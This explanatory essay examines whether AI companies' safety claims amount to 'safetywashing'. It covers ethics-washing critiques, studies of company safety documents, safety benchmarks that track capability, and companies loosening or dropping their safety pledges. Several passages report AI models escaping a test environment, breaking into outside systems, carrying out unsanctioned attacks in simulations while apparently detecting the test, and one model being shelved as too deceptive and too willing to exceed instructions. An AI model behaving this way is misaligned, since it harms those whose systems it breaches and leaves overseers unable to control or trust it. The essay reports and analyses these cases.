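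A safety claim can mislead customers even when nobody lies. Suppose the engineers at the software company spend a year teaching the hiring program to refuse abusive questions, and sincerely call this safety work. A copywriter then describes the product as "safe AI for hiring". If managers knew that the program disadvantaged women and approved the advertisement anyway, they deceived their customers. If nobody had thought to check, the work was honest but narrow. The employer gets the same false impression in both cases, but a fine may deter deliberate deception, while honest engineers need a broader test or a more exact label.

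*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways AI research can be labeled "safety" without deserving it. Readers tend to assume that work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety work. Academics may describe a project as safety work because a funder likes the word. Companies may also report flattering results for public relations, particularly when regulators are watching. Only the last of these looks much like the strategy critics usually have in mind.

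### Ethics as a way to avoid rules

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger saw some of this firsthand as a member of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. According to Green, only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists, and industry representatives dominated it. Metzinger was assigned to draft "red lines" that AI should never cross, but industry members wanted a "positive vision" and removed them. He called the finished guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted, and deliberately vague", and concluded that the industry was using ethics debates as decoration for an investment strategy.

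Metzinger's account is good evidence of how the guidelines became narrower, although it comes from someone who lost the argument. It is weaker evidence that companies gained anything. If they hoped the guidelines would replace law, they were disappointed, because the EU later passed an AI Act that bans some uses outright. The guidelines may have delayed or softened the Act, but his experience of the group is not enough to show whether they did.

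Rodrigo Ochigame made a broader accusation in December 2019, after working in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab and with the Partnership on AI, a coalition founded by Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. According to Green's summary, Ochigame argued that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions, and that companies paid for research and conferences that spread such talk. Ochigame also argued that the Partnership's recommendations on criminal justice turned political questions into technical ones. For example, a court that asks how to make a risk score equally accurate for black and white defendants has skipped the question of whether a score should affect anyone's liberty.

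Some readers replied that Ochigame had ignored the many scholars and activists who use tech ethics to expose harm. But several prominent critics of technology sided with Ochigame. Safiya Noble endorsed the article, and Lilly Irani and Ruha Benjamin made similar comments, including that many people in the area do not call their work "ethical AI". So the disagreement was partly about whom the label covers. The human rights group Access Now gave some support to Ochigame's criticism of the Partnership when it resigned in 2020 and said it had not found that the coalition changed its member companies' attitudes.

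Green argues from cases like these that ethical principles are usually too abstract to rule anything out, and that company ethics boards lack the authority to veto projects. Training and toolkits focus on the choices of individual engineers, who have little power over the business model. Ethical concerns then have to compete with revenue inside the company. Companies also have a financial motive to appear ethical. Alphabet and Microsoft have both warned in filings to the American securities regulator that products seen as unethical could damage their reputations and finances.

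Green compares the removal of Metzinger's red lines to a 1970s meeting at Asilomar in California, held by biologists who were worried by calls for public control of genetic engineering. The organisers left biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and attendees treated what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could credibly discuss. Others remember Asilomar as a rare case of scientists restraining themselves for the public good. Both views could be partly right, because a profession's rules can protect both the public and the profession's independence.

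Green also offers an explanation that does not depend on anyone's motives. In technology companies, "ethics" can mean moral justice, corporate values, legal risk or compliance. When a compliance officer truthfully says that a product has passed an ethics review, meaning that the paperwork is in order, a customer may think the product is just.

### The same charge against "safety"

By the end of 2023, critics were making the same accusation about safety. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, made it against the Bletchley summit. The piece features Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who considers a "safe frontier model" a contradiction. Companies' safety methods make a model's answers more acceptable and reliable, but reliable software is not necessarily safe. For example, a program that schedules lorry deliveries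 might work perfectly but leave the drivers no time to sleep. Software that can do almost anything also becomes so complex that nobody can vouch for it, which engineers call the "curse of flexibility". On this view, programming safety into the model adds only a "safety veneer", and certifying the model cannot solve the problem either. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes the same complaint about the International AI Safety Report, arguing that people mistake a model's reliability for safety.

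The point about drivers and schedules is sound and agrees with the engineers' advice to judge a system in its context of use. Other parts of the AlgoSoc piece are less convincing. It dismisses the danger of AI outwitting people as science fiction, a view that became harder to defend after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in 2026. It also compares OpenAI to the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive ordered contaminated peanuts retested until the results came back negative. Nine people died, and the executive went to prison. The comparison shows how a company can abuse a certificate, but the piece gives no evidence that OpenAI repeated any test until it passed.

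Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic*, makes a more careful argument about hidden harms. People usually consider a thing safe if nothing visibly goes wrong. A hiring program can work as designed and resist hackers, yet reject people for reasons that closely track race or gender. As in the Leeds example, a rejected applicant would struggle to prove this. Someone might notice the pattern if applicants could see the reasons for the program's decisions, so a company can make its product look safer by revealing less.

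Deepak P identifies three kinds of openness that would help: publishing the code and training data, stating the system's objectives, and giving reasons for each decision. The safety debate of 2023 hardly touched on any of them. President Biden's executive order required developers to share safety results with the government but not the public. Critics worry that racist policing software or pay algorithms that keep gig workers poor could go on sale as "safe AI".

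The argument about incentives is strong, but Deepak P has less evidence for the further claim that the new vocabulary had already weakened European law. The claim rests on a comparison between the first draft of the AI Act, in which "safety" mostly meant the safety of people, and a December 2023 press release that referred to safe AI. The Act itself still lists harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

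Britain later showed that a government can also close the gap between name and practice by choosing a narrower name. When it announced that its institute would not focus on bias, it replaced "safety" with "security" in the institute's name. The change made people less likely to mistake the institute for a check on discrimination, but it gave a rejected job applicant no more protection.

### Why some critics defend ethics

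If companies use ethics for show ("ethics washing"), people may dismiss ethics altogether, which the legal scholar Elettra Bietti calls "ethics bashing". Bietti looks for a middle ground between the two in an article for *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*.

Green, who edited the issue, warns defenders of moral philosophy against lending its prestige to superficial company programmes, and warns critics against surrendering the subject to companies. Critics need moral philosophy too, because they cannot call a company's fairness checklist a sham without some idea of what fairness would require.

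Public promises can also be useful to critics, even when the company made them for show. Microsoft had committed not to use facial recognition where it would endanger democratic freedoms. When it then invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company whose technology supported military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank, critics could quote that commitment against it. Employees, journalists and investors can use a promise this way, although embarrassment is usually the only penalty. The promise must be specific enough that people can tell when the company breaks it. It would be very hard to show that anyone had violated Google's principle that AI "should be socially beneficial."

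Critics can also discourage openness. One developer's employee explained that companies already avoid looking bad on environmental impact by reporting nothing. If critics attack a company that publishes incomplete figures more harshly than one that publishes none, they give both a reason to publish nothing.

### What 75 company documents say about responsibility

Much of this argument rests on insiders' accounts and individual cases. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) is a more systematic study of how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety in public. De, Lima and Zou presented it at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. They chose developers of widely used chatbots but left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed business customers.

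They used Google to search each company's website for pages containing at least one of seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They collected the top 25 results for each company and excluded duplicates, broken links, irrelevant marketing and texts by outside authors. By July 2025 they had 75 documents: 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

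De and colleagues used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how language creates and maintains power. One researcher read a random selection of documents and drafted codes, or labels for passages, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". Two researchers then separately tested the codes on five more documents per company, revised them, and repeated this process twice. One of the two coded the whole collection. The team also coded the documents' style, including metaphors, and looked for patterns and omissions.

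They found that the companies spread responsibility widely. The companies promise to test their models and build in safeguards. They expect users to obey the rules on prohibited uses, report problems and avoid trusting the AI too much, a demand that critics of "responsible use" already regard as unfair. They also expect governments to give guidance, and researchers and civil society to collaborate.

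The documents remained vague about who is accountable for actual harms. In one document, Google promises to help shape "responsible governance, accountability, and regulation" but doesn't identify who would face consequences if harm occurred. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine and a patient took it, a reader of these documents could name many people who should have helped prevent this but would struggle to name anyone accountable for it.

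In some of the documents, companies also urge caution about laws that could settle who is accountable. Google recommended changing general liability rules only after thorough research had shown that existing law fails. Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical" as possible. Both positions are reasonable, since a badly drafted law can discourage useful products. But a company that leaves accountability vague and also urges caution about new liability rules stands to gain from the vagueness. This is the closest the study comes to evidence that companies benefit from it.

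Two other patterns are harder to judge. The companies describe safety as a process that never ends. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that it can learn only so much in a laboratory, so it releases systems gradually and learns from their use. This is probably true, but it also excuses some failures in advance. The companies also compare AI to aviation and nuclear power, which De and colleagues interpret as a way to claim authority. Critics could use the same comparison against the companies, because aircraft makers and nuclear plants must satisfy outside inspectors with legal powers.

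The study has several weaknesses as evidence of safety washing. De and colleagues selected documents by search rank, so popular posts may have displaced long technical reports. One of the three companies runs the search engine they used. The final total is exactly three times 25, and they do not explain how they reached it after excluding unsuitable pages.

De and colleagues' coding depended on interpretation, and they give no figure for how often the two coders agreed. They also began with a broad idea of safety that includes equitable access and accountability, so a company with a narrower idea was likely to look evasive. Sometimes their interpretation leaves a company no way to do well. Google, for example, wrote that it would be "undemocratic" to let companies alone set the standards for some contentious uses of AI. De and colleagues took even this as a way for Google to reinforce its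 authority over everything else.

The study also had no comparison group. Car makers and drug companies may also write at length about shared responsibility on their websites and say little about who pays after an accident. If so, the pattern would be common to corporate writing in general, not specific to AI. Finally, public documents cannot show how companies behave, as De and colleagues largely acknowledge. A company might have an executive who answers for every product and never mention it online, or it might advertise a safety committee that seldom meets.

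### Counting OpenAI's words

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied one company, OpenAI, over a longer period. They collected 424 articles published between December 2015 and July 2025 in the news and research sections of its website. They also searched 180 research papers and reports that OpenAI had written or co-written, and kept 30 that used some form of the word "ethics". They used software to count 75 concepts and group related phrases, then read the passages about ethics to see how OpenAI had used the word.

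Only 16 of the 424 web articles, or 3.8 per cent, contained any form of "ethics", and 11 of those used it just once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text. The yearly counts for the web articles include these:

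| Word | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Responsible | 0 | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |

The figures for "ethics" seem slightly low, because they add up to 16 over the whole period, the same as the number of articles, although five of those articles used the word more than once. Even with a small correction, references to safety would far outnumber references to ethics. In 2024, OpenAI's articles referred to safety about 98 times as often.

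By contrast, about 17 per cent of the research papers mentioned ethics, and two of the three that mentioned it most were collaborations with outsiders. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic partners and readers expect the word "ethics", while OpenAI uses "safety" when addressing a general audience.

Counts like these can mislead. The row for "policy" peaks in 2017 because the word has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. There, a "policy" is the rule by which a program chooses its next action. The word became common again in 2023, this time largely in phrases such as "usage policy". Some of the references to safety in 2019 come from the name of Safety Gym, OpenAI's software for testing. The totals also rise when a company publishes more or longer articles, and an article can discuss unfair treatment at length without using the word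 "ethics".

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found "significant ethics washing", but their counts do not support that conclusion. Ethics washing means talking about ethics to improve a reputation, and OpenAI hardly talked about ethics. The counts do support another claim in the paper, that OpenAI framed moral questions as matters of safety and risk, areas where engineers and compliance staff have the most authority. A critic would also need to know what OpenAI did before calling this safety washing, and the researchers themselves recommend comparing such statements with technical practice.

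### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, allow a more direct check. If a company reports a better score on a safety benchmark, the model has either become safer in some particular way or just better at tests. Ren and colleagues tried to distinguish these two explanations in 2024, using models that are now long out of date.

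They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every test to the same average and spread, so that no test counted for more just because its scores varied more. Next they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its rescaled result on each test (*z*), multiplied by that test's weight (*w*) and added up:

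capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1)

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If both lists put five models in the same order, except that the top two swap places, *d* is 1 for those two models and 0 for the rest, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90 per cent. ρ ranges from −100 per cent for opposite rankings to 100 per cent for identical ones.

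Some of the results are below. A higher benchmark score always means a safer result, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score worse.

| What the benchmark tests | Name | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
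| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting tricks that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Ethical conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were almost ability tests themselves, and a company could have raised its score on either by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general ability. A developer that reported only its ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores could present a more capable model as safer, even though, as the bottom rows show, the same model might flatter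 its users more and know more about weapons.

The study's clearest example of how a measure can mislead concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives its confidence as 60 per cent. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. Another is right 90 per cent of the time but always gives its confidence as 95 per cent. It is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.0925 because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Across the language models in the study, Brier scores had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

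### What later studies found

More recent work supports the general finding but complicates it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and set aside eight that were too easy or gave unreliable results. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with scores on ability tests than with scores on other benchmarks on the same subject. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. These patterns held for models from before and after October 2024.

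Exceptions included tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and tests of whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones, neither of which simply measured ability. Models that did well on one of these tended to do badly on the other. Whether another AI model graded the answers was a better predictor of which benchmarks agreed than whether they covered the same subject.

One question in BBQ, a well-known test of bias, is who is strong, given that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may say John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning tests more closely than other tests of bias, and that BBQ is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases. An employer who relied on BBQ to choose a model for the hiring program might therefore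 be comparing reasoning ability rather than bias.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability can depend on which of its scores is used. They tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

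The same study shows how small samples can mislead. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but the relationship disappeared with 18 models. Wang and colleagues call their analyses exploratory, and the 2024 study also had a small sample, of 26 chat models. The 2024 study's figure of "around half" describes one set of benchmarks and one generation of models, so nobody should apply it to the models of late 2026.

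### Why a high correlation is not proof of bad faith

A high correlation with ability tests means that a safety benchmark adds little to what those tests already measure. Its designers may not have known this. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track ability, and that researchers had to measure the correlation. Dan Hendrycks and Steven Basart, two of the study's authors, had helped create the ETHICS benchmark, which had one of the highest correlations.

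Greater ability can also make a product safer. A medical chatbot that knows more about drug interactions will probably give fewer dangerous answers, which benefits users however researchers classify the improvement. Ren and colleagues object to crediting safety research with progress that would have come anyway, and to devoting scarce research effort to it. They say people can exploit the confusion between ability and safety "intentionally or not".

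To show bad faith, a critic would need evidence of what people knew when they made a claim. One part of BBQ, a bias benchmark, gives the model enough information to answer correctly. Its designers included that part as a point of comparison, not as a measure of bias, and scores on it had a correlation of 77 per cent with capability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on it as a safety measure, and they call this a mistake. The correlation alone does not show bad faith, though an internal email pointing out the problem before publication would.

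## Do companies keep their commitments when it costs them?

Outsiders can seldom read the internal emails that would prove bad faith, but they can see what a company does when keeping a promise would cost it a lot of money. Suppose two AI companies promise to test every model for dangerous knowledge about weapons before releasing it, one sincerely and the other for publicity. If the test takes an afternoon and the model passes, both keep the promise and outsiders can't tell which one was sincere. The companies may act differently if the model fails a week before a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

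Keeping a promise is stronger evidence of a company's sincerity when the promise is hard to keep. In an invented example, an observer starts by giving a company a 50 per cent chance of being sincere. If sincere companies keep an easy promise 95 per cent of the time and insincere ones 90 per cent, seeing the company keep it raises that chance only to 51 per cent. If sincere companies keep a hard promise 80 per cent of the time and insincere ones 20 per cent, seeing the company keep it raises the chance to 80 per cent. Seeing the company break the hard promise lowers the chance to 20 per cent but doesn't prove bad faith, because sincere companies sometimes break such promises too.

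### What the scorecards found

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined a year later. These included attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and studying risks to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. On average, companies met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, with 25, and Apple, the last to sign, met four.

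Companies scored best on commitments that also suited their business. All 16 reported what their models can do, which helps to sell them. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the American AI Safety Institute.

That is roughly what one would expect if companies kept easy promises and neglected demanding ones, but the scores can't establish it. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in public. Some points were also too easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its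 partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitments were so vague that the two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. Nobody knows what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also concludes that companies have fulfilled voluntary commitments inconsistently, but it probably relies on this same study, since the best and worst results it cites are identical.

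The promise companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 was much more demanding. Twenty agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks, but eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a document is one of the cheaper things a company can promise, so expense alone doesn't explain the failure. Some of the eight may have seen no penalty for not publishing.

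*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies did publish. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, including whether a company states how much risk it will accept and whether an executive is in charge of risk. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so stronger commitments were evidently possible.

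These scores measure what a company has promised, and a vague promise is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped the Emirati company G42, which came third, to write its framework. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July, covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and three companies failed. The best grade for "existential safety", which includes preparing for a loss of control, was a D+. An overall grade combines too many things to show whether a company kept a particular promise, and eWeek's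 *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs. The institute works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, which may affect what it chooses to grade.

| Company | White House indicators met | Framework score | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the last two columns) | 77% | 20% | C |
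| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | F |

The figures in both columns are accurate, so a company could quote the first in an advertisement and a critic could quote the second. Neither column shows which promises required a company to give something up.

### Promises that companies withdrew or loosened

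Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested its work for the Pentagon. It removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies that share their values should support national security. Keeping the pledge would have meant leaving military contracts to competitors, who were giving up their own restrictions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

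Even if Google is right about democracies, it could have used the same argument in 2018, when it made the pledge. International competition may well have grown fiercer since then, as Google could reply, but that also means the pledge lasted only until it became harder to keep.

The timing of xAI's changes is more awkward. Its February draft safety framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues, who found no clear justification for the changes. In the draft, xAI had also committed to letting outside testers attack its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" show such testers fuller versions of its publications. xAI was entitled to revise a draft, but it could easily have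 published its reasons if they were good. Without them, it looks as if the company removed the limits to accommodate a model that had already exceeded them.

Anthropic used to make one of the clearest promises in the industry. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company would "not train or deploy models" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone. It now recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that pausing alone could leave responsible developers unable to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen when it dropped the commitment.

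Some of the old commitments survive. According to GovAI, Anthropic still promises to maintain at least its existing level of protection when models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic also explained the change at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained revisions elsewhere.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, also defends the company by arguing that it could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair point about the text, but the post also concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that the commitments were binding. That impression was what made the policy so reassuring, and anyone who relied on the headline promise in 2024 learned in 2026 how much the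 caveats mattered.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind loosened their rules in a different way, by making them depend on what competitors do. Under a clause from April 2025, OpenAI can adjust its requirements when a rival releases a high-risk system. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release by how little it adds to the risk competitors have already created. OpenAI's first framework had also included a team effort to find new categories of risk, but by 2025 almost no company promised anything similar.

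The Future of Life Institute concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers accuse them of "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. In the companies' defense, they wrote their first frameworks with little idea of which tests would work. A pause by one company may also do little good if four others carry on, but the companies knew about their competitors when they made the promises.

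### Cases of restraint

OpenAI's framework was tested in August 2026, when the company announced that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities, the level at which the framework called for a halt to development. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Earlier that summer, it had also stopped much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the reporter Deepa Seetharaman wrote in a wire story.

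OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first and that OpenAI kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists the company's internal precautions: it isolated the model more strictly, encrypted stored copies, monitored everything the model did, and required an evaluation that could block internal use.

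OpenAI delayed a valuable product and spent money on security, as its framework led people to expect. It is less clear whether it did exactly what the framework required, because pausing the activities that fall short of a security standard may not be the same as halting development, and outsiders don't know which activities continued. The precautions also did not prevent harmful behaviour in tests. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, although it often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation.

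On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was too deceptive, and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It also did worse than its predecessor on one evaluation of whether it stayed within its authorised task and another of whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

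The decision was costly. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt, since talk of danger can make a product sound powerful. But investors had lately been reacting badly to such talk, as OpenAI must have known.

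It is less clear that OpenAI was keeping a promise. The thresholds published in its framework don't limit how often a model may deceive its user, so outsiders could not have predicted the decision from them and still can't tell where "the bar" was. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers have to take the company's word that the later model met the bar the earlier one missed.

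Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 had a more visible cost. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use, but Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that its models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. Anthropic kept both limits, and the government ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and labelled it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors.

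This happened in the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, so the company loosened one commitment while it suffered heavily for keeping another. The limits it defended were also narrow, covering only two uses. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers acknowledged them but still criticised "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Anthropic and a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians.

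### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's rewritten policy is now also being tested. On 10 November 2026, in the second amendment to the filing for its planned share sale, the company disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Eight days earlier, it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of the filing and the policy behind them.

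Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was close to that. The other is for the pace of AI progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did at the earlier rate. AI's own contribution must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling that came only from hiring twice as many people would not count. The trend must also look likely to produce still greater acceleration.

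The company may "observe or expect" the doubling, and in this case it expected it. The rule is sensible because progress shows up in test results only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for the results would act too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR, which had access to some of the unpublished data, thought an earlier public report had understated the acceleration.

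According to GovAI, the policy now commits Anthropic, at this threshold, to pursuing the relevant goals in its published roadmap. The company's main plan is to record all critical work on AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models are aligned, and risk reports that outsiders review. The policy does not require a pause, whereas the old promise would have required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were adequate before training the next model.

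A pause would also be extremely expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. On his reading, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Reaching the threshold would therefore be dangerous, but it would also mean the business plan had worked.

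Two days after the announcement, little had visibly followed. Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. The plans involve months of work, so it would be unfair to call this a failure yet. Anthropic's record on the roadmap so far is a limited guide to whether it will carry them out. In April it reported meeting two goals: launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report. Recording and monitoring everything its researchers do while they race to build the next model will be much harder.

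Anthropic deserves some credit for having a threshold clear enough that it could tell when it had crossed it. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A company with that wording could be in Anthropic's position today and never have to announce it. Anthropic may also have had a legal motive for its candour, since a company that sells shares can be sued for hiding an important risk from investors.

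### Which cases become public

Even OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public through the Wall Street Journal, and the company confirmed it only afterward. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites the Journal's report that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Companies can take longer to disclose bad news. When OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data, the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks, according to Jackson.

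People who leave a company are another source of evidence. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. The criticism is more credible because Robinson was in a good position to know how the company treated its safety reports and gave up a senior job. But the resignation shows only how one informed person judged the company, and does not by itself identify a promise that OpenAI broke. Colleagues who were satisfied also had little reason to speak publicly.

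The published cases can't show what share of costly commitments companies keep, or whether that share is rising, because both restraint and misconduct can go unreported. A company that abandons a risky project in its first week will probably never mention it, and neither will one that quietly makes a test easier.

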